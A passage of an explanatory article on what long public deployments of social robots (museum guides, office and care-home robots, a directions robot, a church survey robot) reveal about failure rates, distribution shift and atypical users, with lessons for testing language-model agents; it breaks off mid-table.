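# What long public deployments of social robots show about robustness, and what follows for testing language-model agents

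## What is a public deployment of a social robot, and what is a robustness gap?

A social robot interacts with people through speech, gaze, gesture or other social signals, usually to provide a service. It may be a talking head on a reception desk, a wheeled guide in a museum, or a humanoid that greets shoppers in a mall. Since the late 1990s, research groups and companies have put these robots in public places, some for an afternoon and some for years. A public deployment is a period in which the robot serves whoever turns up in an ordinary place, with no one recruited or trained beforehand. Robots that worked well in tests have often failed in these deployments in ways their builders did not foresee. People who test language-model agents, a newer kind of autonomous system, are now also interested in the records of those failures.

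### The parts of a social robot

The robot runs several programs in sequence. Cameras, microphones and distance sensors record the surroundings, and perception software detects where people are standing, which of them is talking, and whether that person is addressing the robot. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. A dialogue system infers from the text what the person wants and selects a reply or a task. If the task involves moving, navigation software plans a route past people and furniture. Motors, a loudspeaker or a screen then carry out the action.

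Each program works from the output of the one before it and usually has no other access to what happened. Suppose a museum visitor asks where the coats are, and the speech recogniser writes "boats". The dialogue system finds the ship gallery, and the navigation software plans a route there. Both do their jobs correctly, but the robot leads the visitor to the wrong room.

Speech recognition is an unreliable first step in such a chain. According to *Towards an Extensible Benchmark for Spoken Dialogue with Social Robots* (2026), what a robot picks up depends on the quality and placement of its microphones, the layout of the room, the background noise and how loudly people speak. A designer can choose the microphones but not the site's noise or visitors. Standard benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a recogniser will work in these conditions. *Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot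 and colleagues, 2025) tested four leading recognisers on eight collections of difficult recordings, including accented, noisy, impaired and spontaneous speech. The four had similar scores on standard benchmarks but differed a good deal on the difficult recordings, including in their tendency to hallucinate, that is, to produce text that nobody had spoken.

A good dialogue system can tolerate many errors in a transcript. *From Woofs to Words* (2026), which describes a talking robotic guide dog, reports a test in which the researchers randomly deleted, inserted or substituted characters in the user's answers, with a probability of 0.3 at each character. The robot's dialogue system lost only 5.2% accuracy, while a simpler system that looked for keywords collapsed because the damaged words no longer matched its list. Random typing errors are easier to handle than speech recognition errors, though.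 "Elevxtor" still looks like "elevator", but a speech recogniser often writes a real and plausible word instead of the correct one. If it writes "boats" when the visitor said "coats", the word itself gives no sign of the mistake.

### Laboratory studies and public deployments

Much of what researchers know about how people interact with robots comes from laboratories. *An Introduction to Causal Inference Methods for Observational Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023) names randomised laboratory experiments as one of the most common methods in the field. In these experiments, researchers recruit participants, tell them what the robot is for and give them a task. They vary one thing, such as the robot's height, and measure another, such as how persuasive people find it. This is a good way to find causes, but it also means that every participant came to use the robot, knows roughly what to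 say to it, and probably feels some duty to be patient.

In a public deployment, a robot operates among people who have not been given a task, many of whom only want to get past it. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) describes a robot that sold drinks in a university hallway for about three weeks, six hours a day. The experimenters stayed away except to check on it and restock it when no customers were around. Passers-by could use it or ignore it. The researchers had programmed some errors into the robot to see how people would react, and it also made others they had not planned.

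Field encounters show natural behaviour, but *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) points out that nobody can reproduce an individual encounter. Laboratory experiments are easier to repeat, but their value depends on their ecological validity, which is how well their results generalise to the real world.

The robustness gap is the difference between how well a system performs in testing and how well it performs in real use. If a café's ordering robot gets 95 of 100 orders right in a quiet office and 70 of 100 at the counter, the gap is 25 percentage points. Measuring the gap requires both figures, but the one from real use is often missing, as in *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026). The developers tested their speech recognition in a laboratory, with one person speaking from about a metre away.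 The character error rate (roughly, the share of characters the system got wrong) was 6.7% with the robot standing still and 7.2% with loud simulated background noise, similar to the 7.9% for a hand-held microphone. They also ran the system at Expo 2025, the world's fair in Osaka, but could not collect data there for privacy reasons, so there is no error rate for several people talking in a real crowd.

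A common cause of the gap is distribution shift, which occurs when the people, requests and conditions a system meets in use differ from those on which developers built or tested it. Ramnauth (2025), in *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Regulation Therapy*, a Yale dissertation largely about robots for autistic users, reports that detection software in people's homes mistook faces on televisions, toys and pictures for real ones. Speech transcription became unreliable when there was background speech from other people or a broadcast. Gaze-tracking models trained on data from neurotypical adults often failed with autistic children.

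Distribution shift can also affect hardware. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot in a university rotunda that drew more people than its team expected. It moved more than it had in testing, and after several hours one of its motors overheated and had to cool down before the team could restart the robot. On a rainy day, people who would normally have walked straight through stood around inside, so the crowd around the robot was different from the day before.

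A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. As with a robot, an early mistake can spoil later steps. Developers now release these agents in open deployments, to users they neither select nor supervise. People who have to test an agent before release can draw on the robot records, which go back more than 25 years, for evidence about autonomous systems left with untrained strangers.

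### What the long studies cover

*Long-term interactions with social robots* (Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues, 2025) reviews 120 long-term studies from 2003 to 2023. The last full review of such work, in 2012, covered 24. The 2025 abstract defines "long-term" as the same users having "more than three sessions across 3 consecutive days". The adapted version in Ramnauth's dissertation uses a slightly lower threshold of three or more sessions on at least three separate days, and the collection includes studies with exactly three sessions.

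In either wording, the word refers to how often the same person meets the robot. A robot that tutors one child on four afternoons can qualify, but a robot like Lindsey, which guided visitors around an English museum for years, does not, because the visitors keep changing. Ramnauth lists excluding such deployments as a limitation of the review. Ramnauth also notes that the 2012 review counted receptionists and mall guides but warned against broad conclusions because the studies were few and the settings very different.

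Most of this work took place in settings unlike a lobby or a mall. Researchers ran 103 of the 120 studies outside laboratories, including 35 in homes and 33 in schools. Only four studies concerned services or workplaces, and one of those was about a mobile shoe rack at a yoga studio. In 73 studies, one person interacted with the robot at a time. The average study had about 25 participants. Where the reviewers could calculate or estimate each participant's total time with the robot, it averaged about nine hours and ranged from ten minutes to 120 hours.

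People who spend nine hours with a robot learn its quirks, but a shopper may spend only half a minute with it. The review is therefore good evidence of how regular users change over weeks, but weak evidence of how well a robot works with strangers. Evidence about strangers has to come from reports on individual sites, which use different measures and are hard to combine.

It also matters whether a person is controlling the robot. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls a robot that seems to act by itself. Ramnauth classes 91 of the 120 studies as fully autonomous, 18 as non-autonomous and 10 as a mixture. A hidden operator is not a problem when researchers want to learn how the public treats a robot, as Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024) did with two trash barrel robots in New York in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*. But the study cannot test the robot's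 ability to do anything the operator does for it, such as steering or understanding speech. Anyone who credits the robot's software for a smooth Wizard of Oz session will underestimate the robustness gap.

Research teams closely watch the robots they deploy and publish what they learn, but companies deploy robots to serve customers and have little reason to publish fault logs. The academic literature therefore probably has the least information about the robots with the most hours of service. Research and commercial robots overlap, since academics buy commercial ones. A quarter of the studies in the review used NAO, a small humanoid sold off the shelf, and only seven used new custom-built machines or prototypes. *Introducing M* (2026), which presents a new modular robot, observes that each area of long-term research has come to depend on a few platforms. Some, such as NAO and Jibo, are commercially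 fragile, and others never leave the laboratory that built them. Both problems make it hard for other groups to repeat the work.

### Which deployments reach the record

Deploying a robot in a public place requires permission from the people who run the site. *Into the Wild* (Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues, 2025) describes repeated failures to get that permission for a multilingual robot at two sites. The first was a student support centre at a British university, where the team sent numerous emails to get one meeting with a manager. Later a new manager arrived who had not known about the project, and the team had to explain it again. They settled on January 2024, a busy time when new students arrive, but the management changed again shortly before the start and the centre cancelled the deployment by email. The team spent several months rebuilding the relationship. They showed videos and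 every dialogue the robot might hold to the staff, and explained that they needed only a table. The study finally ran just before the 2024/25 academic year.

The second site was a Scottish charity that supports refugees, asylum seekers and migrant workers. The paper's first author had been volunteering there, but the staff still refused at first because they had not seen the robot working and could not imagine it in the room where they advise people. After a live demonstration they agreed, but preferred to have the robot in their lounge, where visitors relax and can choose whether to use it. A manager first suggested that the robot help people enrol in English courses, but the staff did not want to open their database and the colleges did not cooperate. The team and the charity eventually agreed that the robot would explain how to use a bicycle-rental scheme and its app.

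Both refusals were eventually followed by a deployment. A team that gives up after a cancellation email has no field data and usually publishes no paper. Bu and colleagues also found that getting permission took a substantial amount of time in New York, so the difficulty is not limited to these two sites. Negotiation also changes the deployments that go ahead. The lounge was calmer than the advice session the researchers had first proposed. If hosts elsewhere negotiate in the same way, published field results come from friendlier sites and easier tasks than a randomly chosen lobby would offer, and they understate the robustness gap by an unknown amount.

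Failures that happen after the robot is in place can also go unreported. Liang and colleagues argue that academic publishing gives researchers no incentive to submit negative results, so research groups repeat one another's mistakes. They give the overheated motor as an example of a problem that final reports sometimes omit. Their remedy is a checklist of 48 topic cards, sorted by phase (before, during and after the deployment) and by domain (the robot, the people and the public site). The card on site visits, for instance, lists visiting at the time of day when the robot will run, testing the Wi-Fi in several spots and looking for gutters and staircases. They based the cards on their own deployments, with a combined 42 years of experience, and revised them after interviews with six other researchers. The checklist can help a team prepare, but it does not include how often each problem occurs,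 so readers cannot get failure rates from it.

Tian, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Failing forward*, organised a workshop on failures at HRI 2026, the field's main conference, in Edinburgh. They asked for accounts of failures that are rarely presented in ordinary conference sessions. Two workshops in 2025 had already produced a rough catalogue. Some failures are predictable, such as a flat battery or a lost network connection. Others surprise the team, such as a crowd swarming the robot or a conflict among the people in charge of the site. Small oversights in planning or communication had grown into major breakdowns, often caused more by participants, bystanders or researchers than by the robot. The organisers planned the 2026 meeting as in-person only because they believed people would not otherwise talk candidly about failure, and they let participants decide whether to publish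 their written accounts.

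## What breaks when a robot works in public for years?

A few teams have kept robots in public buildings for months or years and published what stopped the robots. The reported rates range from one failure every few days to about 25 a day. Much of that range comes from differences in what each team counted as a failure, though the robots and sites also differ.

### The Mobot museum robots

One of the earliest long records comes from Pittsburgh. In *The Mobot Museum Robot Installations* (2003), Nourbakhsh, Kunz and Willeke describe four robots that they deployed over five years and that together operated for more than seven years. Three were museum guides. Chips began work in May 1998 in the dinosaur hall of the Carnegie Museum of Natural History. Sweetlips followed a year later in the same museum's wildlife hall, and Joe Historybot started in July 1999 in the atrium of the Heinz History Center.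 The three drove more than 840 km in total without direct supervision, according to Nourbakhsh's paper in the workshop proceedings *Robots in Exhibitions* (2002).

The team redesigned almost everything from one robot to the next except the wheeled base, the programming language and the code for avoiding collisions. That code steered by the latest ultrasonic readings and kept no map, so engineers could easily work out why a robot had moved a certain way. Sonar is inaccurate at close range, and a robot occasionally got stuck beside a wall. This happened less than once a week, and the team accepted it as a trade-off for cautious driving.

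The response to faults changed much more. At first Chips sent a message to a pager as soon as it detected a failure. The team then added a simple routine that checked the result of each task and, if the task had failed, reset the device and tried again. For example, Chips recharged by plugging itself into a wall socket. If the battery voltage did not rise, the robot backed out into the hallway and repeated the whole approach. The program was the same each time, but small differences in the surroundings usually made a later attempt work. The team eventually used retries for battery, video and wheel-sensor faults too.

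Each site also needed its own changes. Chips navigated using brightly coloured paper markers at the ends of hallways. At the Heinz History Center, changing daylight from large windows made the markers harder to see, so the team had the software track several at once and search again for any it lost.

With all this in place, the robots ran for an average of 72 to 216 hours between failures, or three to nine days if those hours include nights. The team could raise this average only with great effort, and never for long. The remaining failures were fairly random, such as a failed tyre or light bulb. After the first two years, the robots could detect nearly all of their own failures, so they rarely broke down without alerting anyone.

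The team also learned how its robots should talk to visitors. Chips played two-minute videos, and presentations that long drove audiences away. Sweetlips let visitors choose the theme of the tour, and Joe answered questions and asked some of its own. Chips and Sweetlips had simulated moods that shifted over the day, but most visitors stayed only a few minutes, too short a time to notice the change. Joe instead reacted to what was happening around it, for example by complaining when someone kept standing in its way.

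All the robots were out of service by April 2002, for reasons that had little to do with faults. Jay Apt, the museum director who had championed them, retired. They cost the museum more than $10,000 a year in labour and parts, mainly new batteries every three months. Mobot, the company set up to sell the technology, went out of business after years of slow sales of a $200,000 system following the dot-com crash. The museum's staff had also got used to the robots, and with Apt gone the museum had little reason to keep them.

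### Lindsey's seven kinds of failure

Lindsey, a wheeled robot with a touch screen and a moving head, has guided visitors around The Collection, an archaeology museum in Lincoln, England, since 2018. It was still running in 2023, after more than 15,000 interactions with visitors, according to the University of Lincoln's *Guiding Robot Guides* (2023). Visitors can choose one of four tours or ask the robot to take them to a single exhibit, and nobody tells them how to behave with it.

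*In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment* (Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide, 2023) gives the most detailed public count of a social robot's failures. It reports 11,325 failures in this deployment between January 2019 and October 2022 and sorts them into seven types. The robot had completed more than 446 days of autonomous operation since 2018 and driven over 1,300 km.

Two of the types are safety stops. Pressing an emergency button cuts power to the motors until someone releases the button by hand, which the robot asks people to do when it next tries to drive. If a bumper on the base detects a collision, the software blocks the motors and the robot asks for a slight push. The software unblocks the motors once the robot registers that it has moved.

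In a navigation failure, the robot is so close to an obstacle that its software cannot plan a route. The robot stops, asks someone to drag it clear, and then starts again. In a localisation failure, the software can no longer determine where the robot is. The robot can recover by driving around in an uncluttered space or by returning to its charging station, which has a known position, so it asks visitors to fetch a member of staff to move it there.

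The fifth type occurs when the robot is in a part of the gallery that staff have closed to it, for instance during a school visit. Closures take effect at once, so the robot may already be inside the area, or it may drive in by mistake. It then stops and asks visitors to call a member of staff to push it out.

The last two types depend on what users do. At certain points in a tour, the robot asks whether to go on, and if nobody answers for a minute, it records that the users have walked away. If users deliberately stop the interaction, the robot records a separate type and says goodbye. The team wrote no recovery procedure for either type.

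| Type of failure | Total | Help that worked | Help that did not work | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency button pressed | 340 | 166 (49%) | 0 | 174 (51%) |
| Bumper pressed | 3,525 | 3,220 (91%) | 0 | 305 (9%) |
| Navigation failure | 1,631 | 706 (43%) | 379 (23%) | 546 (33%) |
| Localisation failure | 121 | 7 (6%) | 32 (26%) | 82 (68%) |
| In a prohibited area | 44 | 0 | 15 (34%) | 29 (66%) |
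| Users walked away | 470 | – | – | – |
| Users stopped the interaction | 5,194 | – | – | – |

Users helped in more than 85% of the emergency-button and bumper stops, but in only about 63% of the navigation, localisation and prohibited-area failures. Del Duchetto and colleagues suggest that people help more readily when the action is easy to understand. The emergency-button stops do not fit this explanation very well. Releasing the button is simple, yet users did it only 49% of the time. Bumper stops were ten times as common and raised the combined rate. Some people may have pressed the button on purpose. Nourbakhsh noticed in Pittsburgh that certain visitors would push any large red button to see what happened. Such visitors may not want to release the button, or may have left before the robot asks for help.

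The 63% also combines types of failure with very different results. People gave some help in two-thirds of navigation failures, but in only about one-third of localisation and prohibited-area failures. Help almost never worked in those last two cases. It restored localisation in 7 of 121 cases and got the robot out of a prohibited area in 0 of 44. A visitor cannot easily solve either problem alone, and has to leave the robot, find a member of staff and persuade them to come. The team also counts an attempt as unsuccessful if the robot doesn't recover before its current task ends, so help may sometimes have arrived too late.

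The result for prohibited areas is partly due to the design. The robot may not drive in an area that staff have closed, so if it is already in one, it stays there until someone pushes it out. Letting it leave by the shortest route would probably solve much of the problem, though staff might not want a robot moving through a group of schoolchildren.

Del Duchetto and colleagues argue that asking for help is still worthwhile for the three harder types of failure, because successful help is more likely than no help. This is true of the three types combined, with 713 cases of successful help and 657 of no help, but only because most of those cases are navigation failures. For localisation failures, there were 7 cases of successful help and 82 of no help.

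The success rates are not directly comparable either. The team counted every released button and every push as a success because the robot could then move again, even if it got stuck a metre further on. But they counted a navigation recovery only if the robot then reached its destination. Some of the gap between 91% and 43% may come from this stricter test.

### Is a visitor who leaves a failure?

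Half of the robot Lindsey's failures (5,664 of 11,325) were users walking away or stopping the interaction. Del Duchetto and colleagues call these social failures. The robot looks much more reliable if they don't count as failures.

*Learning on the Job* (Del Duchetto and Hanheide, 2022) reports that the robot Lindsey gave more than 2,300 tours in 103 days and that visitors completed only about 18% of them. The robot uses its camera to estimate how engaged people are, and visitors who seemed less engaged at the first stop were less likely to continue. The researchers then let the robot use these estimates to learn what order to show the exhibits in and when to add more detail. After a couple of months, visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour and were 30% more likely to finish. These changes would not have kept visitors longer if they had been leaving only because they ran out of time, so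 the improvement is some evidence that the way the robot gave tours caused at least some of the earlier departures.

But longer tours are not always better. The learning method gave the robot a positive reward at every step, which favoured longer tours whether or not visitors wanted them. And if the 30% is a relative increase on the original 18%, more than three-quarters of tours still ended early. Those visitors probably didn't all have a bad experience.

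Nourbakhsh describes an evaluation of Chips that supports the more generous reading. Only 4% of visitors stayed with the robot for at least half an hour, compared with 40% for a human guide, but 74% stayed for five to fifteen minutes, and some returned later. Chips's recorded talks lasted about 15 minutes, according to Carnegie Museums' *Closer Look*, so a visitor who left after ten had heard a good part of one. Adults also did better on all six factual questions after a tour than before. For example, correct answers on whether all dinosaurs lived in the same period rose from 50% to 92%.

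In Lindsey's log, people deliberately stopped the interaction eleven times as often as they walked away without answering. When a visitor tells the robot to stop, it responds as its designers intended. The published table does not include how far into the tour people were or why they stopped, so a visitor who wanted lunch after four exhibits is in the same row as one who could not understand the robot. Without that information, it makes more sense to report departures separately from technical failures.

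The choice greatly changes the failure rate. The daily figures below are approximate because the 446 days include some operation in 2018, before the failure log begins.

| What counts as a failure | Number | Per day of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the log | 11,325 | 25.4 |
| Everything except users leaving or stopping | 5,661 | 12.7 |
| Only navigation, localisation and prohibited-area failures | 1,796 | 4.0 |
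| Only robot stops that users' help did not resolve | 1,562 | 3.5 |

The recovery rate also depends on which failures are counted. Users resolved 4,099 failures, which is 36% of all logged failures but 72% of those for which the robot could ask for help. The Mobot figure of one failure every three to nine days probably leaves out anything that a retry fixed, so it is not evidence that robots were more reliable in 2002. Comparing the two projects fairly would require applying the same definition of failure to both logs.

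### Recovery in stages, and help by design

Lindsey runs software from STRANDS, a European project that put robots in an office building and a care home. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2017) reports four deployments in 2014 and 2015, totalling 104 days of operation and 116 km of driving. In the offices of the security company G4S, the robot checked, for example, whether fire doors were open. In the Vienna care home, it guided visitors, displayed information and accompanied walking groups.

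The researchers measured how long a robot ran before it failed unrecoverably or needed expert help it had not requested. Help that people on site could easily give did not end a run. In 2014 they aimed for 15 days, and the longest run lasted seven. The next year they aimed for 30 and reached 28. Because a robot can last a long time by doing nothing, they also measured how much of its permitted working time it spent on tasks. In the 28-day run, the robot spent about 51% of that time on tasks.

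When the robot could not find a path, it first waited, cleared its record of nearby obstacles and tried again, in case a person had been in the way and had since moved. If that failed, it reversed along the route it had just taken, using a camera to see behind it. If that failed too, it asked for help by voice and on its screen until it was free. A pressed bumper cut off the motors, so the robot then had to ask for help immediately.

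Del Duchetto and colleagues report that about a third of all failures in STRANDS needed human help after the automatic remedies had failed. Hawes and colleagues instead counted individual recovery attempts, and one failure can lead to several. In 2015, 707 of 1,700 attempts to recover from navigation failures worked, as did 177 of 325 after bumper stops. When the robot got stuck on carpet, it sent more speed to the motors, which worked 16 times out of 263.

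STRANDS had a 54% success rate for bumper recoveries, far below Lindsey's 91%, although both robots asked people to push them. STRANDS counted a recovery as successful only if no other failure followed within a minute or a metre, while Lindsey's counted as soon as someone pushed the robot. Visitors in Lincoln may be more helpful than office workers, but the different rules could explain much of the gap.

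Because bystanders can help a robot recover, its reliability also depends on who is around. Hanheide's *Adaptive Long-Term Autonomy* includes an analysis of a robot's routes through an office. The robot was more likely to finish a route without a recorded navigation failure at times when more people were likely to be there, because they could free it and the researchers did not count their help as a failure.

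Hanheide also reports on another care-home deployment, in spring 2016, with no engineers on site. The longest run lasted 25 days, including eight days off, up from 15 days in 2015. The robot completed 1,890 tasks, up from 865, but it had about twice as many working hours available and spent only 40% of them on tasks, down from 54%.

The CoBots at Carnegie Mellon University relied on people from the start. These wheeled robots delivered messages, carried objects and accompanied visitors to meetings. They had no arms, so they asked people to operate lifts for them (Stuede, Westermann and colleagues, *Sobi*, 2021). They also depended on people to find the objects they were to carry, because they could not safely enter tight spaces (*UAV and Service Robot Coordination for Indoor Object Search Tasks*, 2017). Such help is a rescue, meaning human help without which the system would not have finished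 its task, but the designers had planned for it and called the arrangement symbiotic autonomy.

Biswas and Veloso (2016), in *The 1,000-km challenge*, used data from the CoBots mainly to test how well the robots kept track of their position. Hawes and colleagues report that the four CoBots covered 1,006.1 km in 1,279.5 hours over three years. That is almost nine times the distance in STRANDS, but it was split into 3,199 runs, which averaged 0.31 km and about 24 minutes. The 43 STRANDS runs averaged 2.7 km and nearly two and a half days, including time on the charger. The CoBots could not charge themselves, so staff had to intervene between runs. Their record is good evidence that a robot can find its way around a building for years, but weaker evidence that it can be left alone there.

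Sobi, a guide robot at Leibniz University Hannover, asks supervisors for help when it can't recover its position on its own. It first turns slowly to look for something familiar, then restarts its localisation software and turns again. If that fails, it sends a list of supervisors a message with a link. One of them opens the link and marks the robot's position on a map or drives it remotely, which usually takes less than a minute. In a 16-day test, Sobi patrolled one floor for 66.6 km. Sobi's approach looks better suited to localisation failures than Lindsey's because the request goes directly to someone who can fix the problem, but a supervisor must always be available.

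Wang and Christensen reported extensive hardware, software and interaction failures in just one month of running a tour-guide robot called TritonBot, as Del Duchetto and colleagues note. Some faults take longer to appear.

### Faults that designers expected and faults that came later

The developers of Lindsey had anticipated the failures in the robot's table. They wrote software to detect when people pressed the buttons, when the robot bumped into things or got stuck, and when visitors wandered off. But they could not always fix the faults they expected, and their procedure for a lost robot worked in 6% of cases, about as often as the STRANDS remedy for carpets.

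The table is less informative about faults that nobody expected. It covers only failures that visitors could help with or were directly involved in, so it has no row for a dead computer or a broken motor. The 446 days also exclude the pandemic lockdowns and periods when the robot was out of order. Lindsey worked on fewer than a third of the 1,400 calendar days between January 2019 and October 2022. Lockdowns and ordinary closing days explain much of the difference, but the excluded days probably also include the worst breakdowns.

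STRANDS shows these faults more clearly because Hawes and colleagues recorded what ended the runs. In 2014, most runs ended because the team's own software crashed or froze. They fixed those problems, and in 2015 only two of the seven runs ended because of bugs in their code. Four ended because of hardware or software from outside the team, which lists USB drivers, power cables and network problems among the typical causes. The other ended when a decorator switched the robot off. The 28-day run stopped because the motors no longer responded to commands, a fault later fixed by a firmware update. If that fault took four weeks of running to appear, a two-week trial would have missed it.

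Mechanical wear takes even longer to appear. Besides the tyres and batteries in Pittsburgh, *Robots in Exhibitions* includes a case from the Museum for Communication in Berlin, where three robots entertained visitors. After months of daily use, a drive-shaft connection came loose on the robot that played ball. That robot sped up and slowed down more often than the others, so its connection wore out first. The engineers then modified the part on all three.

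Changes at the site are harder to plan for, because they depend on people who may not be thinking of the robot. The decorator in the STRANDS building was there to do a job, and the teachers in Lincoln wanted their pupils to pay attention. Designers can prepare for a specific change once they know about it, as the Lincoln team did by letting staff close off areas. But that feature left the robot stuck inside the closed area 44 times, and visitors could not get it out in time.

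## How do the people who turn up differ from those the robot was designed for?

Lindsey's log records how often visitors left a tour, but not what they wanted from the robot. Researchers studied this for a robot that gave directions in a Microsoft office building. Only about a third of its interactions were with people who needed directions, and it did much better in those than in the rest.

### The Directions Robot

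The Directions Robot is a NAO that stands on a table near the lifts, with a separate camera and microphones. It tells people how to get to offices, meeting rooms and toilets, and points the way with its arms. In *What Went Wrong and Why?* (2017), Andrist, Bohus and colleagues analysed 173 interactions from eleven days.

A trained annotator watched the recordings and sorted the interactions into four types. In real requests, people needed directions. In exploratory interactions, people asked for directions out of curiosity about the robot or to test it. In out-of-domain interactions, people talked about something else, such as the weather. The rest were mistakes, in which the robot spoke to someone who did not want to talk or spoke when no one was there. The annotator also rated the robot's performance in each interaction from 1 ("completely broken") to 10 ("perfect").

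| Type of interaction | Number | Average length | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real request | 56 (32%) | 26 s | 6.5 |
| Exploratory | 43 (25%) | 42 s | 4.1 |
| Out of domain | 51 (29%) | 18 s | 3.3 |
| Started by mistake | 23 (13%) | 9 s | 2.7 |
| All | 173 | 25 s | 4.5 |

Half of the interactions went badly, scoring 3 or less, and 38% went well, scoring 7 or more, so few were close to the average.

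To find out what had gone wrong, the team divided the interactions into 995 turns, each running from the start of one robot utterance to the start of the next. For each turn, the annotator imagined a competent person in the robot's place and judged whether the robot had spoken at the right time and whether it had said something appropriate. The content was wrong in 439 turns (44%), for example when the robot gave directions to the wrong room. The timing was wrong in 277 (28%), for example when the robot talked over the user. Both were wrong in 154 turns, so 562 (56%) had at least one problem.

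Two of the researchers then traced each problem to the earliest component that had failed. Suppose the face tracker loses a user who has turned her head. The engagement model, which determines who is taking part in the conversation, then marks her as gone, and the dialogue system makes the robot say goodbye. Here the face tracker counts as the cause. The most common causes were the engagement model, speech recognition and the dialogue system. Engagement failures were most frequent in interactions that the robot had started by mistake (44%), and speech recognition errors in exploratory and out-of-domain interactions (12% each).

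Assigning each problem a single cause makes problems easy to count, but it does not show how much fixing that cause would help. Andrist and colleagues point out that several components can fail at once, and that fixing an early one does not necessarily improve the whole system. Developers may have trained a later component on the earlier one's mistakes.

The team also tested how well different problems predicted an interaction's score. Always guessing the average score gave a mean squared error of 10.48. Using the share of turns with timing problems reduced this to 8.64, and using the share with content problems reduced it to 5.72. The annotator's scores therefore depended more on what the robot said than on its timing. Predictions based on speech recognition failures alone had an error of 8.83, and those based on engagement failures alone had an error of 9.03, but using both reduced it to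 6.66. The robot seems to need both to hear people correctly and to recognize whether they want to talk in order to score well.

### How the mix of users changes the score

The overall score is the average of the four types, weighted by how often each occurred:

(56 × 6.5 + 43 × 4.1 + 51 × 3.3 + 23 × 2.7) ÷ 173 ≈ 4.5

A test made up only of real requests would have given the same robot a score of 6.5. The two-point robustness gap comes entirely from who used the robot and why. Out-of-domain interactions account for about 0.9 points, exploratory ones for 0.6 and mistaken starts for 0.5.

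The same calculation gives a rough estimate for a different crowd. *Are You Messing with Me?* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2016) reports an earlier sample from the same building in which people had a real need only 19% of the time. If each type's score stayed the same and the other three types kept their relative sizes, the overall score would fall to about 4. A team that compared the two averages might think the robot had got worse.

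It is less clear that a laboratory test would have produced the score of 6.5, and nobody ran that comparison. Laboratory participants who are told to ask for Room 3800 don't need to go there, so they may behave more like the explorers, who scored 4.1. The explorers' interactions were longer, and the robot asked them for unnecessary or badly chosen confirmations more often (15% of turns, compared with 9% for real requests). But participants with instructions probably keep to requests that the robot can handle.

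The labels are another source of uncertainty. The annotator classed an interaction as real if it showed any sign of a real need. Andrist and colleagues chose this rule because they thought a deployed robot should assume people are sincere unless it is highly confident otherwise. An earlier study of the robot, *Directions Robot* (2014) by Bohus, Saw and Horvitz, used the opposite rule, classing an interaction as a test if it showed any sign of testing. It found a real need in only 14% of properly started interactions, compared with 32% of all interactions in 2017. Some of that difference probably comes from the change in rules.

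The 2014 rule may also have made the robot look better. The robot eventually answered 83% of the 154 questions about directions correctly, and everyone with a real need got a correct answer. But the signs of testing included using the robot repeatedly and staying after getting directions. Someone who had to start again because the robot misunderstood them could therefore have been counted as a tester, and the figure for real needs would have left out that failure.

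In 2017 one annotator rated most of the interactions, and a second checked 35 of them. They agreed well on the type (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and less well on content problems (0.64) and timing problems (0.59). Both judged as outside observers, so a curious visitor might have enjoyed an interaction that the annotator scored 3.

The speech technology is also old. The 2014 version could recognise only phrases that fitted a prepared grammar. If someone asked about the robot's favourite food, it would at best say "Pardon me?" and at worst mistake the question for a request for directions.

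### Can a robot tell what people want?

A robot that could detect when someone was only testing it could explain what it can do or join in the joke. In the 2016 study, Andrist and colleagues had the robot tell 28 users that people sometimes like to play with it, then ask whether they were just testing its abilities. Of the 15 users whom the annotator considered playful, four admitted it, six denied it and five left. Of the 13 with a real need, seven said no, and five became visibly annoyed or gave up and left. A "no" was therefore almost as likely to come from a playful user as from a sincere one, and the question irritated or drove away some users who needed help.

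*Do You Really Want to Know?* (Makatchev and Simmons, 2010) describes a robot receptionist at Carnegie Mellon University that sometimes pretended not to know an answer and asked whether the user knew it. Over three months, in at least 16.7% of the interactions in which it did this, the user had asked a question they already knew the answer to. The true share is probably higher, since some users who knew the answer would not have bothered to give it.

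A robot must also judge whether someone wants to talk. In the first week of the 2014 study, the Directions Robot used a simple rule based on the size and position of a person's face and how often the face was turned towards the robot. It started 18% of its 249 interactions by mistake, mostly with people who were walking past. The team then trained a model on labelled video. On recordings, the model misclassified 4.9% of frames, compared with 22.2% for always choosing the more common answer. When the robot used the model the following week, mistaken starts fell to 6% of 250 interactions, but the share of interactions it ended too early rose from 8% to 22%, often because users had briefly turned to someone else or moved while laughing.

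The results on recordings did not show this trade-off. It was a bad trade-off because a mistaken "Hi!" does little harm to a passer-by, while a robot that stops in the middle of giving directions has failed at its main task.

Bohus and colleagues also excluded 51 interactions with an employee's small child from the second week's figures because they considered the sequence atypical. These would have made up 17% of that week's interactions. The child's height, small face and position at the edge of the table led the robot to make one wrong decision after another. Small children are unusual in an office but common in museums and malls.

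The choice of data can hide the same kind of problem in newer work. In *When to Say "Hi"*, Schiffmann, Struth and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide whether a robot should wait, greet a visitor or listen for a greeting. The robot was a Furhat, a head with a projected face, at the Deutsches Museum Bonn. The model chose correctly 73.6% of the time on recordings it had not seen. But the team used only recordings of people who came alone and were fully visible to the front camera, and everyone had already pressed a red buzzer to consent. Accuracy could be considerably lower for other visitors. The robot's built-in camera could also lose track of very tall or short people, which ended their interactions early.

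### Visitors to a church

Blair, Gregory and Foster (2025) placed a Furhat robot in a large working church in the United Kingdom for three days. It asked visitors survey questions as they left and answered questions about the church's history, in six languages. Blair walked around the building watching people and taking notes. Their paper, *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*, describes ten kinds of atypical user, including crowds that gathered around a conversation and a person who insulted the robot. The other eight each broke an assumption behind the design.

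| What the design assumed | What some visitors did |
|---|---|
| The camera can see a user's face. | They filmed the robot with a phone, which hid their face. |
| Someone who comes close and looks at the robot wants to talk. | They stared at it, did not answer and walked away. |
| A consent sign informs people without getting in the way. | They stood in front of the robot to read the sign, then left. Others saw them and decided not to wait. |
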